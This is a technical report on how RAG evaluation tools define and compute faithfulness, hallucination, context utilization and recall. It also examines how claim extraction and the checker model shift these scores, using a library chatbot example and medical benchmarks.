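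Bal and Puhan saw the same effect when they removed the retrieved text altogether. Without any context, their generator's answers scored 0.978 for faithfulness, compared with 0.893 to 0.902 with the five retrieval methods. They were also much less relevant to the question, scoring 0.287 against 0.658 to 0.701. Bal and Puhan recognise the high faithfulness score as an artefact, since an answer can't contradict a text that isn't there. By that logic the score should have been exactly 1, so the checker presumably reported a few contradictions even though there was no text to contradict. If faithfulness required support from the retrieved text, any factual claim in these answers would have lowered the score.

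Their other conclusion about faithfulness is harder to accept. The five retrieval methods scored almost the same, and Bal and Puhan take this as a sign that their prompt, which told the generator to use only the retrieved passages, prevents hallucination. But the default rule counts a claim with no basis in the passages as faithful, so the scores don't measure how much the generator added. The similar scores suggest only that contradictions were about equally common with all five methods.

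*Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) offers some evidence on which rule is closer to human judgment. Ragas and DeepEval both used GPT-4.1-mini to score 172 news summaries that people had rated for consistency with the original article. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.676 for Ragas and 0.395 for DeepEval. This fits the idea that readers object to invented details as well as contradictions. But the two tools also use different prompts and steps, so the difference in rules may not explain the whole gap.

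### Settings that change faithfulness

DeepEval extracts a list of facts from the retrieved text and compares the answer's claims with that list. Users can limit the number of facts. If the limit left out the £5 late fee, nothing on the list would contradict a6, and the library answer would score 6/6 under the default rule.

Another of DeepEval's modes has a model called Jev judge the answer as a whole on three points, instead of counting claims. The score is a weighted average. Half the weight depends on whether the retrieved text supports every claim, a quarter on whether the answer is free of contradictions, and a quarter on how much of the answer is grounded in the text. The library answer fails on the first two points. If Jev marked both as failures with full confidence and rated the answer as two-thirds grounded, the score would be only 0.17.

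Meshkov argues that a medical system needs stricter scoring than a casual chatbot, and proposes a method with adjustable strictness. The checker assigns each claim one of five levels of support, worth between 0 and 1. A setting called temperature controls how much the weakest claims lower the average, and a further penalty applies to claims on the lowest level. If a5 and a6 are both on the lowest level, the library answer scores 0.00 at the strictest setting, 0.44 at the middle one and 0.79 at the most lenient. Meshkov describes the middle range as very close to Ragas and DeepEval, but here the penalty puts the score well below both.

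Adjustable strictness is reasonable, since one wrong dose can outweigh ten correct statements. But readers can't interpret the score without knowing the temperature. Reporting the plain share of supported claims as well would help, because it means the same thing for a hospital and a chatbot.

### Adding a knowledge graph

MedRAGChecker changes the meaning of faithfulness by using information from outside the retrieved text. It looks claims up in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which drugs treat which diseases. The text checker estimates the probability that the retrieved text entails a claim, and the graph provides a second score, between 0 and 1, for how plausible the claim is. Ji and colleagues convert both numbers to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and take a weighted average:

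combined log-odds = β × text log-odds + (1 − β) × graph log-odds

The text checker had accepted, with 93% probability, the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, but the claim's graph score was only 0.05. The combined score was 0.18, so the tool labelled the claim as not entailed. These scores imply that β was about 0.26, which gives the graph roughly three quarters of the weight. Equal weights would have given a combined score of 0.46.

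Rejecting the aspirin claim is right for the patient, but the retrieved text hasn't changed, and a generator that repeated it accurately loses credit because the text was incomplete. Faithfulness now partly measures correctness, so a developer who sees a low score can't tell whether the generator departed from the retrieved text or the text itself was poor.

The weighted average can also raise a score. Suppose the text checker gives a claim a probability of 0.30, because the passages hardly mention the subject, and the graph gives it 0.90. With the same β, the combined score is about 0.80, and a claim with little support in the passages counts as faithful. Ji and colleagues were worried about the opposite error, in which a weak graph score pushes a claim towards "contradicted" although the text strongly supports it. They recommend a restricted version, selective gating, which uses the graph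 only when the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3. This happened for 12.3% of the claims they could link to the graph. The restriction also prevents increases like the one above.

The choice of graph also affects how many claims are labelled as contradicted. For the generator Meditron3-8B, the student checkers labelled 14.6% of claims as contradicted when they used the text alone. Adding DRKG, a graph built for finding new uses for existing drugs, raised this to 27.3%. With BioPortal, a larger collection of medical vocabularies, it was 15.7%, or 13.5% with the restriction. DRKG covered 62.7% of the pairs of medical terms in the claims, and BioPortal covered 94.2%. Ji and colleagues attribute most of the difference to this gap in coverage, because claims missing from DRKG tended to get low scores and be wrongly labelled as contradicted. The two graphs also hold different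 kinds of information, so coverage may not be the only cause.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile with the method. Selective gating can only lower a claim's support, so it should never increase faithfulness. Yet faithfulness rose for all three generators, in one case from 62.3% to 69.6%. Some other step must be responsible, perhaps the one that turns the combined scores back into labels. Ji and colleagues also report that when the text-only and combined verdicts differed, people agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. These percentages total more than 100%, but a person's label can match only one of two opposite verdicts, so they can't both describe the same disputed claims.

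A knowledge graph is still a sensible way to look for dangerous statements that the retrieved text supports. A developer who uses one should keep its result separate from the text label, so that faithfulness and medical correctness remain two scores.

### Hallucination and self-knowledge

Ji and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of answer claims that the evidence contradicts. The rate for the library answer is 1/6, because the late fee is wrong. Ru and colleagues' measure also counts the claim about the charger, which gives 2/6. DeepEval has a separate hallucination metric that compares the answer with a context known to be correct, regardless of what the retriever returned.

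Ji and colleagues also scored the same answers, all from the generator Med42-Llama3-8B, with three tools. Ragas has no hallucination score.

| Question set | Faithfulness, MedRAGChecker | Faithfulness, Ragas | Faithfulness, RAGChecker | Hallucination, MedRAGChecker | Hallucination, RAGChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 88.9% | 89.5% | 87.2% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| MedQuAD | 87.6% | 84.7% | 83.9% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
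| LiveQA | 82.5% | 74.9% | 70.8% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| MedRedQA | 82.4% | 82.1% | 81.5% | 6.4% | 8.2% |

The answers are identical within each row, so the differences come from the tools. On LiveQA, switching tools changes the faithfulness score by 11.7 points, more than many changes to a RAG system would. Higher faithfulness and lower hallucination scores don't show that a tool is more accurate, though the paper marks them as the best values in each row. MedRAGChecker would also be expected to report lower hallucination rates because its definition leaves out neutral claims.

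Self-knowledge also has two meanings. In RAGChecker, Ru and colleagues define it as the share of answer claims that are in the reference answer but in no chunk. Ji and colleagues give the checker an empty text and count the answer claims it still marks as supported. Their score therefore depends on the checker's training, and it can include claims that the chunks also support. For Med42-Llama3-8B on PubMedQA, their faithfulness, hallucination and self-knowledge scores are 88.9%, 4.7% and 32.7%. These add up to 126.3%, which would indicate a bug under RAGChecker's definitions.

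### Context utilization and context recall

Ru and colleagues define context utilization as the answer's use of the relevant information in the chunks. By that definition, with chunk-by-chunk checking, the library answer scored 0.75. In Ragas, the same name refers to the ranked precision score with the generated answer in place of the reference answer. The Ragas score is 1.0 because chunks d1, d2 and d3 all contributed to the library answer and come before d4, even though the answer left out the weekday rule and got the late fee wrong.

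Databricks, whose data platform offers the Ragas metrics, describes Ragas' context utilization as a measure of how effectively the answer uses the retrieved context, which is closer to RAGChecker's meaning. An older version of Ragas' *Context Recall* describes context utilization as context recall without a reference answer. A developer comparing old and new Ragas results for context utilization may therefore be comparing recall with precision.

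Claim recall is defined more consistently. Ragas' current *Context Recall* uses the same formula as this report, the share of reference claims that the retrieved text supports. But ValidMind's documentation describes the Ragas metric as counting whole sentences. The library's reference answer has three sentences, and the last one combines the weekday rule with the late fee. With chunk-by-chunk checking, the weekday rule fails and the whole sentence fails with it, so recall is 2/3 by sentence and 4/5 by claim. Ragas also has variants that ignore claims and count how many chunks from a reference list the retriever found.

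Tools that use the same formula can still count different claims as supported. In the first example on the current Ragas page, the reference answer places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and the only retrieved text is "Paris is the capital of France." The recall score is 1.0, but it should be 0 by the definition of entailment used here, because the text never mentions the tower.

### What to report with the scores

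Naming the tool is not enough to make scores comparable, because defaults and definitions change between versions. Printing the formulas helps a great deal. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) calls its metrics "RAGAS-inspired" and gives a formula for each, along with the judge model and the number of chunks. Its context relevance score is the similarity between vectors for the question and the retrieved text, so scores of about 0.72 do not show that most of the retrieved text was relevant. The retriever found the correct chunk among its top three for only 28.5% of the questions.

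For someone else to compare the three scores with their own, a report should state:

- the formula for each score, the tool's version and any settings that affect the calculation;
- whether neutral claims count as supported, and whether the checker used anything besides the retrieved text;
- how the checker decided that a chunk was relevant, whether it used the reference answer or the generated one, and whether the order of the chunks affects the score;
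- the number and size of the chunks, and whether the checker read them separately or together;
- the extractor and checker models, with their prompts;
- how the evaluators averaged the scores and treated refusals.

Evaluators should also publish the labels if they can. Meshkov tried four sets of weights on the same stored verdicts without running the judge model again. A reader can calculate most of the scores in this section from each claim's label (entailed, neutral or contradicted), the chunks that support it and the order of those chunks. Labels that record only "supported" or "unsupported" are less useful, because they don't show how many of the unsupported claims DeepEval's default rule would accept.

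## Extracting claims from the answer

In the library chatbot example, the answer's six claims were given. In a real evaluation, the number and wording of the claims depend on the extractor, and the checker evaluates only the extracted claims. If the extractor leaves out a detail that the generator invented, no later step can find it. If the extractor adds a detail that isn't in the answer, the generator's score drops because of the extractor's error.

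### What the extractor has to decide

The cheapest unit is a whole sentence, because ordinary software can find sentence boundaries without a language model. But one invented detail makes a whole sentence unsupported, so scores by sentence are much lower. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had a language model grade answers from five models against Wikipedia in both ways. Depending on the model and the subject, 35% to 58% of sentences were correct, compared with 65% to 79% of claims. (They removed subjective claims before grading but kept every sentence, which may explain part of the gap.)

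Sentences in these answers contained about five claims each. In GPT-4o's biographies, 79% of claims were correct. If errors fell at random, only about 31% of sentences (0.79 to the fifth power) would have no errors, but the grader passed 53%. Either errors tend to fall in the same sentences, or the grader missed some when it graded whole sentences.

The claims extracted from a sentence can vary in size. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure this size as atomicity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim. Claims with one, two and four facts have atomicities of 0, 1 and 2. Splitting a single fact further produces fragments with an atomicity of −1. For example, they split the fact that *The String* is a collection of poetry and get "String exists".

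The extractor can write claims as short sentences or as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. Ji and colleagues use triples such as ["Ibuprofen", "may cause", "GI bleeding"] because they look up the subject and object in a knowledge graph. Triples suit facts that link two named things but are awkward for a statement like "Waiting times exceeded six months", which has no obvious second thing to name.

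A claim also has to make sense without the rest of the answer. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and won the Nobel Prize in 1921. A simple split leaves a second claim that begins with "He", and a checker can't tell who that is. The paper's repair step puts the name back. Often the name is in an earlier sentence, so an extractor that works sentence by sentence needs to see some of the surrounding text.

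Splitting an answer into claims can easily lose hedges, negations and conditions, especially when the claims are triples, which have no separate place for them. Ji and colleagues tell their extractor to put them in the relation where possible. The relation then reads "may cause", "is not recommended for" or, when the object is "taken with food", "reduces X when".

Finally, some sentences aren't claims. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) leaves out statements such as "I spoke with your doctor" and expressions of sympathy, because no medical source could confirm them. In a RAG system, a closing line like "I hope this helps" would lower the faithfulness score if the extractor turned it into a claim. But an instruction such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" contains medical advice that could be wrong, so an extractor should reword it as a statement and keep it.

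Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, have a model make these decisions in a fixed order. For each sentence, the model gets the user's question and the two sentences on either side, and then it:

1. decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable, and keeps only that part;
2. replaces pronouns and other vague references;
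3. notes relationships that the claims must preserve, such as cause, comparison, negation and who said what;
4. splits the sentence into claims.

If the model can't resolve a reference in the second step, it has to report this instead of guessing. This omits a claim but avoids a misleading one. Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) follows a similar order but selects sentences, resolves ambiguity and extracts claims in separate stages. Magomere and colleagues do everything in one model call because each extra stage adds cost and delay.

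### One sentence extracted well and badly

Suppose a parent asks the library chatbot about laptops for children. The retriever finds this text: "Only people aged 16 or over may take a laptop home. Younger visitors may be able to use one in the branch if a librarian is free." The generator outputs, "Children under 16 can't take a laptop home, but they may be able to use one in the branch if a librarian is free." A good extractor produces two claims:

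- Children under 16 can't take a library laptop home.
- Children under 16 may be able to use a laptop in the branch if a librarian is free.

The text entails both, so faithfulness is 2/2. A bad extractor might produce four claims from the same sentence.

| Badly extracted claim | What went wrong | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 16 can take a laptop home. | The negation is missing. | Contradicted |
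| Children under 16 can use a laptop in the branch. | The hedge and the condition are missing. | Neutral |
| A librarian is free. | A condition has become a statement. | Neutral |
| They may be able to use one. | "They" and "one" could mean anything. | Depends on the checker's guess |

Faithfulness is now 0/4 or 1/4, although the generator did nothing wrong.

GPT-4o-mini made these mistakes when Huang and colleagues gave it the extraction prompt from Min and colleagues' *FActScore* and a sentence about what doctors may recommend if a patient's tests are rare or uncommon. The model listed "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon" as two facts, and the recommendation, without its condition, as a third.

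Extraction errors can also inflate the generator's score. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) warns that an extractor may change a false statement into a true one. The checker then accepts a claim the generator never made, and the original error is not counted.

### How each error changes the score

Suppose an answer contains eight supported claims and two unsupported ones, and the checker never makes a mistake. The correct faithfulness score is 0.80. The next table shows the score after a single extraction error.

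| What the extractor does | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Extracts all ten claims correctly | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Misses one unsupported claim | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Misses one supported claim | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| Invents one unsupported claim | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| Splits one unsupported claim into three | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| States one supported claim four times | 11/13 = 0.85 |
| Merges a supported claim with an unsupported one | 7/9 = 0.78 |
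| Changes an unsupported claim into a supported one | 9/10 = 0.90 |

The row on splitting is for a case where all three parts are unsupported. In the row on merging, the supported half gets no credit because a text must support the whole claim.

The score ranges from 0.67 to 0.90 with the same answer, the same chunks and a perfect checker. The score can also be correct when the list of claims is wrong, because errors can cancel out. An extractor that misses one unsupported claim and invents another still gets the correct score of 8/10. A developer who used its list to find the generator's mistakes would miss a real mistake and investigate one that the extractor invented.

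Omissions follow a simple general formula. Let S be the number of supported claims and U the number of unsupported ones, and suppose the extractor misses a share *a* of the supported claims and a share *b* of the unsupported ones. Then:

measured faithfulness = S(1 − a) ÷ [S(1 − a) + U(1 − b)]

The effect is easier to see in the ratio of supported to unsupported claims, which is S/U in the answer itself:

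measured ratio = (S/U) × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

If the extractor misses supported and unsupported claims at the same rate, the faithfulness score doesn't change, even if it misses many. For example, an answer with 8 supported and 2 unsupported claims has a score of 0.80. An extractor that misses a quarter of each leaves 6 supported and 1.5 unsupported claims on average, and 6/7.5 is still 0.80. But if it misses 10% of the supported claims and half of the unsupported ones, the score rises to 7.2/8.2, or 0.88. If the rates are reversed, the score falls to 4/5.8, or 0.69.

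Omissions bias the faithfulness score only if the extractor misses supported and unsupported claims at different rates. There are two reasons to expect this. An extractor may skip vague statements because they are hard to turn into claims, and vague statements may also be harder to support. It may also keep the main point of a sentence but drop a date or qualification, which the generator is perhaps more likely to have made up.

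If extraction misses supported and unsupported claims at the same rate, the average score over many answers stays correct, but the score for a single answer can still be wrong. In the example, where 8 of 10 claims are supported, missing a supported claim lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.78, and missing an unsupported one raises it to 0.89. If every claim is equally likely to be the missing one, the missing claim is supported eight times in ten, so the average is 0.8 × 7/9 + 0.2 × 8/9 = 0.80.

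### How well extraction works

Ji and colleagues call extraction a "standard and solved step", and have some evidence for it. Two people rated the claims that their three main student models extracted from answers to 100 questions. The averages were 4.62, 4.73 and 4.97 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the raters' agreement was fairly good (a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

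They also inspected 50 sets of extracted claims by hand. Twelve sets had a claim split too far, eight had several facts merged into one claim, and three had an invented claim. They consider the excessive splitting "benign" because the checker can still verify both halves. They consider invented claims rare and say the checker catches them by labelling them neutral.

The table above doesn't support the first of these views for a single answer, since splitting an unsupported claim into three lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Their own answers are shorter, with about three to five claims each, so one split changes the score more. If three of four claims are supported, the correct score is 0.75. Splitting the unsupported claim into two lowers it to 3/5, or 0.60, and splitting a supported claim into two raises it to 4/5, or 0.80.

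Over many answers, however, over-splitting may well be harmless, provided that whether a claim is split is unrelated to whether it is supported. If the extractor is equally likely to split any of the four claims, the average score is ¾ × 0.80 + ¼ × 0.60 = 0.75, which is correct. The same holds for any number of claims. The inspection didn't test whether splitting and support are related. They could easily be, because a long, detailed claim gives the extractor more to split and the generator more to get wrong.

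Merging, by contrast, lowers the average score even when it happens at random. With eight supported and two unsupported claims, there are 45 possible pairs to merge. In 44 of them at least one claim is supported, and merging lowers the score to 7/9. Merging the two unsupported claims raises it to 8/9. The average over all 45 pairs is 0.78, compared with 0.80 without merging. Ji and colleagues note that the checker can still verify a merged claim if all its parts are supported. But merging two supported claims still reduces the number of supported claims by one, and merging a supported claim with an unsupported one makes the combined claim count as unsupported.

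Labelling an invented claim neutral doesn't solve the problem either, since neutral claims count as unsupported. In one of their examples, an answer mentioned ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, and the extractor added that doctors prefer them to another class for diabetic patients. The checker correctly rejects this claim, but that lowers the generator's score. The effect on an average score is small if such claims are as rare as they appeared in the inspection. One invented claim lowers the score of an answer with four supported claims from 1.00 to 0.80, and if that happens in 6% of answers, the average falls by about 0.012.

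The inspection had no category for omissions, which can do more harm than over-splitting. In one of the paper's examples, both models seem to omit a claim. The answer says that metformin is the first-line treatment for type 2 diabetes and works by reducing glucose production in the liver. The paper lists one claim from the teacher model, GPT-4.1, and two from the student, all three about glucose. Unless the example is abridged, neither model extracted the claim about first-line treatment.

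### When the extractor changes the result

Studies that keep the answers and the checker fixed and change only the extractor give the clearest evidence that extraction matters. Huang and colleagues did this with 300 answers to patients' questions on Reddit. A language model had produced the answers by rewriting doctors' replies to add explanations and some sympathy. The researchers compared three extractors: the *FActScore* prompt, their own MedScore prompt, and a model trained for the tool VeriScore, which is meant to keep only verifiable claims.

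| Extractor | Claims per answer | Supported by medical literature | Supported by the doctor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 45.3% | 80.9% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 63.0% | 93.4% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 65.2% | 94.4% |

The score in the last column is the closest to faithfulness in a RAG system, since it compares each answer with the text it was based on. Changing the extractor moves that score by more than 13 points. The difference is 20 points against the medical literature, where the checker read five retrieved passages per claim.

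Extracting fewer claims reduces the number of supported claims as well as the total, so by the omission formula the score rises only if the extractor drops a larger share of the unsupported claims than of the supported ones. Huang and colleagues think VeriScore's results are slightly too high because it extracts so few claims, which makes the divisor small, but that can't be the whole explanation. On their second dataset, of answers that people wrote on Yahoo, VeriScore again extracted far fewer claims than MedScore (2.5 per answer against 6.9) but scored lower when the claims were checked against the literature (56.2% against 61.3%).

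VeriScore also extracted no claims from 15% of the Reddit answers and 54% of the Yahoo answers. The scores exclude answers from which an extractor wrongly extracted nothing, so each extractor's score covers a different set of answers. One Yahoo answer mentioned starvation and laxatives as ways to lose weight, advised against them, and added that quick weight loss is never healthy. VeriScore extracted nothing from it. The *FActScore* prompt produced nine claims, including one about what the phrase "however do not recommend" indicates. MedScore produced three, including the warning about quick weight loss.

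The low scores with the *FActScore* prompt seem to come more from bad claims than from bad answers. Two annotators labelled every claim extracted from three of the Reddit answers. They judged only 14 of the 75 *FActScore* claims valid, compared with 28 of 39 for MedScore and 9 of 10 for VeriScore. The most common faults in the *FActScore* claims were unverifiable statements and references that made no sense out of context (21 claims each), followed by repetition (18). Three answers are a very small sample, and the MedScore prompt was written with this dataset in mind. Still, it is unsurprising that the *FActScore* prompt does badly on advice, because it was designed for biographies, where almost every sentence states a plain fact about one person.

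Filtering the claims afterwards may not fix this. Huang and colleagues ran MedScore's claims through Core, a filter meant to remove repeated and unfaithful claims. Core removed about 40% of the claims from the Reddit answers, but the share of valid claims in the small labelled sample rose only from 72% to 73%.

Repetition was also the main fault in a larger human comparison. Magomere and colleagues had three annotators judge the claims that four extractors produced from 25 model responses, without knowing which extractor each claim came from. The *FActScore* prompt covered the content as fully as the best of the others but scored close to zero for uniqueness. The annotators marked uniqueness yes or no for each sentence, so the low score means that nearly every sentence produced some overlapping claims, not that nearly every claim was a duplicate.

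The effect of repeated claims on faithfulness depends on which claims the extractor repeats. If it states all ten claims in the example twice, the score stays the same, at 16/20 instead of 8/10. If it repeats mainly the easy ones, the score rises, as with the supported claim that appeared four times. Trivial claims also raise the score, because almost any checker will accept them. The annotated material included claims as trivial as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

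Long lists of claims do more harm when an evaluator accepts a text only if every claim passes. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent. A fully supported sentence then passes about 90% of the time if the extractor splits it into two claims (0.95²), but only 57% of the time if it splits it into 11 (0.95¹¹). These claim counts are realistic. For single sentences written by PerplexityAI, the *FActScore* prompt produced an average of 10.8 claims, and the extractor that Magomere and colleagues trained produced 2.4.

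Their results fit this explanation. In four tests with that rule, using the same checker and the same base model for extraction, macro-F1 averaged 67.7 with the *FActScore* prompt, 74.7 with a VeriScore prompt and 76.0 with their trained extractor. A better prompt alone therefore achieved most of the improvement. With their own prompt and no training, a model with 405 billion parameters did no better overall than one with 70 billion.

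### The best claim size depends on the checker

No single claim size suits every evaluation. Lu and colleagues tested several checkers on claims of six sizes and found that each was most confident at a different size. With retrieved passages, Llama3-8B was most confident about claims with one fact, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model about claims with two, and a small T5 model trained for fact-checking about claims with four. Confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities the checker assigns to "true" and "false", correlated strongly with accuracy across their tests (0.88).

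They then trained a small model to decide, claim by claim, whether to split further. They rewarded it whenever a split made the checker more confident. For text by PerplexityAI, accuracy on claims with two or four facts rose by an average of 0.12 over existing prompts. For the other dataset, text by ChatGPT, accuracy was lower than with the *FActScore* prompt in five of the six comparisons, and about 0.12 lower on average across all six. The paper's abstract presents the 0.12 gain as an average across datasets, but it comes from the PerplexityAI text alone.

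Lu and colleagues suggest that the ChatGPT claims were too hard for the checker, so the training made it more confident but not more accurate. This seriously limits the use of confidence to choose a claim size, because a developer without labelled claims can't tell whether confidence has risen without accuracy. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2025), by Qisheng Hu, Long and Wang, also found that the benefit of splitting claims depends on the checker. Lu and colleagues summarise the finding as splitting helping weak checkers more than strong ones because it gives them simpler statements to judge.

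Developers of a RAG evaluation therefore need to test the extractor and the checker together, because a claim size that suited an old checker may not suit a stronger one. Scores from two RAG systems are comparable only if the same extractor processed the answers of both.

### Errors that never become claims

An extractor can also fail because it has no way to express the error. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a language model insert one error into each of 300 correct medical statements and recording its location. For the 295 statements with a usable location record, they then counted how often at least one extracted unit overlapped the error.

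| Unit | Share of errors that some unit overlaps |
|---|---|
| Sentences | 100% |
| Clauses | 99.7% |
| Triples | 59.3% |

Although the test counted a single shared word of four or more letters as an overlap, the triples overlapped with only 59% of the errors. The rate was highest for wrongly described mechanisms (79%) and lowest for altered relations (44%). When the error was the word "Norway" in place of another name, the extractor produced no triple. For the false phrase "protective against their growth", it produced only triples about other things. A checker can't reject a claim that was never extracted, so the system could identify at most 59% of these errors.

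This is *b* in the omission formula, and its value is about 0.41. Its effect on faithfulness depends on *a*, the share of correct statements that the triples miss, which the study didn't measure. If the extractor caught every correct statement, the example answer would score 8/9.18, or 0.87, instead of 0.80. If it missed correct statements just as often as incorrect ones, the score would stay at 0.80, but the list would still omit about 41% of the incorrect statements.

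Chen and colleagues tested only one system that uses triples, an earlier one of their own. It first finds medical names in the text and then assigns a relation to each pair. An extractor like the one Ji and colleagues use, in which a language model writes the triples directly, might miss far fewer errors, but a similar test is needed to confirm this. A developer can easily run one by inserting known errors into some answers and counting how many appear in the extracted claims.

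### Measuring extraction quality

Most measures of extraction quality cover one or more of four properties:

- completeness, meaning that the claims together contain everything checkable in the answer;
- correctness, meaning that the answer entails each claim;
- uniqueness, meaning that the claims don't repeat one another;
- standalone meaning, meaning that a reader can understand each claim by itself.

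Correctness here is about the answer, not the facts. If the generator got the late fee wrong, a correct extraction keeps the wrong fee.

Huang proposes automatic measures for the first three. For completeness, a model joins the claims and estimates the probability that they entail the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original text entails. For uniqueness, the model groups claims that entail one another and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of claims in each group. Four different claims score ln 4, or 1.39. If three of the four mean the same thing, the score is 0.56, and a single claim scores 0.

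An evaluator needs to measure completeness, correctness and entropy because each is easy to satisfy alone. If an extractor returns the whole answer as one claim, its output is complete and correct but has an entropy of 0. A list of random, unrelated statements has high entropy but is neither complete nor correct. Entropy also rises with the number of claims, so evaluators can use it to compare extractors on the same text but not on texts of different lengths.

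Evaluators need a separate check that each claim makes sense on its own. Tran and colleagues count how many of the names, dates and numbers in a sentence appear in at least one claim. By that count, the Einstein example gets a full score even before the repair, because his name is in the first claim, although the second claim begins with "He".

Another approach is to compare the extracted claims with a reference list, but the result depends heavily on the measure. Ji and colleagues compared the claims from their three main student extractors with those from the teacher model, GPT-4.1. BERTScore, which uses a language model to match words by their meaning in context, gave F1 scores of 78 to 84 out of 100, while counting shared words gave 12 to 24.

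Word overlap is too strict a test of whether two claims mean the same thing. "Metformin works by reducing hepatic glucose production" and "Metformin reduces hepatic glucose production" have the same meaning but share only four of their eight distinct words. In experiments by Tran and colleagues, a score based on sentence vectors was 15 to 32 points higher than one based on word overlap.

Measures based on meaning give some credit to claims that merely concern the same subject, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. In Tran and colleagues' example, the two Einstein claims have a similarity of 0.41, although one is about relativity and the other about a prize. An extractor that left out the prize, and so lost half of the content, would still get a precision of 1, a recall of (1 + 0.41)/2 = 0.705 and an F1 of 0.83.

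BERTScore seems to have a similar floor. Ji and colleagues excluded a fourth student from their main comparison because its extraction had failed, producing barely more than one claim per answer. It still scored 45.7 on BERTScore, compared with 0.2 when scored by shared words. A BERTScore of 78 is therefore less impressive than it would be on a scale that started at 0.

Med-Qwen2-7B scored lowest of the three student models on both automatic measures, but the human raters scored it highest, at 4.97 out of 5. It also extracted the fewest claims, 3.25 per answer compared with 4.70 and 5.28 for the others. The raters may have judged only the claims they saw and not looked for missing ones, which would favor a short, clean list.

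All of these comparisons measure agreement with GPT-4.1, so a student that copied its omissions would not score lower for them. They also don't distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones, and the bias in faithfulness depends on that difference. To estimate the bias, someone has to read a sample of answers beside the extracted claims, write down which claims are missing, and check whether the chunks support them.

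## Checking claims against the retrieved text

Even if the list of claims is perfect, the checker that labels them can reject a claim that the text supports or accept one that it doesn't. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Both rates depend on which model does the checking, how its instructions define support, and how much text it reads at once.

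### Prompted models and trained checkers

The simplest checker is a general language model that is given the claim and the retrieved text and asked whether the text supports the claim. The alternative is a smaller model trained only for this task. Developers used to build such models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, but many now train them on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims.

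*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds on 12 datasets, one of which, RAGTruth, covers hallucinations in RAG. It reports macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Checker | Type | All 12 datasets | RAGTruth | Cost of about 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 76.1 | 81.8 | $7.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 83.0 | 89.1 | $11.40 |
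| GPT-5.2 | Prompted | 86.1 | 89.2 | $15.30 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | Trained | 80.7 | 86.9 | not given |
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | Trained | 86.4 | 86.8 | $0.10 |

The model behind FaithLens scored only 56.3 before its training. Afterwards it slightly outscored GPT-5.2 at less than a hundredth of the cost, although GPT-5.2 did better on RAGTruth, the dataset closest to a RAG evaluation. Stronger general models have come out since. *GauntletScore* (2026) presents a newer checker that matches the best published ones on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that supplies 11 of the 12 datasets. The checker also stores the answers and passages behind each verdict, so a developer can trace a surprising one.

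Si and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 split the claims in these datasets into smaller ones. No checker's average changed by more than half a point, and GPT-5.2's fell slightly. Splitting text that already consists of claims doesn't seem to help these checkers much.

### What counts as support

Si and colleagues count a claim as faithful if "a generic reader would affirm" that it is true according to the document. Ji and colleagues are stricter. They prompt GPT-4.1 to require explicit support in the text and to use no outside knowledge. The same claim can get different labels under the two rules. In the library example, chunk d3 gives a laptop loan period of seven days and a late fee of £5 a day.

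| Claim | What links it to the chunk |
|---|---|
| You can keep a laptop for a week. | Paraphrase |
| Returning a laptop three days late costs £15. | Inference |
| The fee is high because laptops are expensive to replace. | Outside knowledge |

Any sensible checker should accept the first claim and reject the third. The second is harder to judge because the chunk never mentions £15. An ordinary reader would agree with the claim, but a checker that requires explicit support may reject it. A generator that does a lot of arithmetic or summarising would then get a low score even when its reasoning is sound. Adding a few labelled borderline examples to the prompt is probably more useful than writing a longer definition.

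Instructions can also override the choice between separate chunks and joined text, as in the prompt from Ji and colleagues. GPT-4.1 reads all the passages together, but it may label a claim as entailed only if at least one passage supports it. The library's weekday rule follows from two chunks together, so it should come out as neutral. If one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it, the claim meets the definitions of both labels, and the prompt gives no way to choose between them.

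Telling a model to ignore outside knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four large models to list everything in a summary that its source didn't support. The best reached an F1 of 0.67. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, but their two main faults are still worth testing for. They treated details missing from the summary as errors, although they had been told to check only what the summary stated. They also accepted claims that were true but missing from the source.

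A checker that sees one claim at a time has fewer chances to make the first mistake, but the second can directly distort faithfulness scores. The retrieved text about the Golden Gate Bridge didn't mention six lanes, but a model that learned the number in training may accept the claim anyway. Specificity is then lower for unsupported claims that happen to be true, and the faithfulness score becomes closer to a measure of factual correctness.

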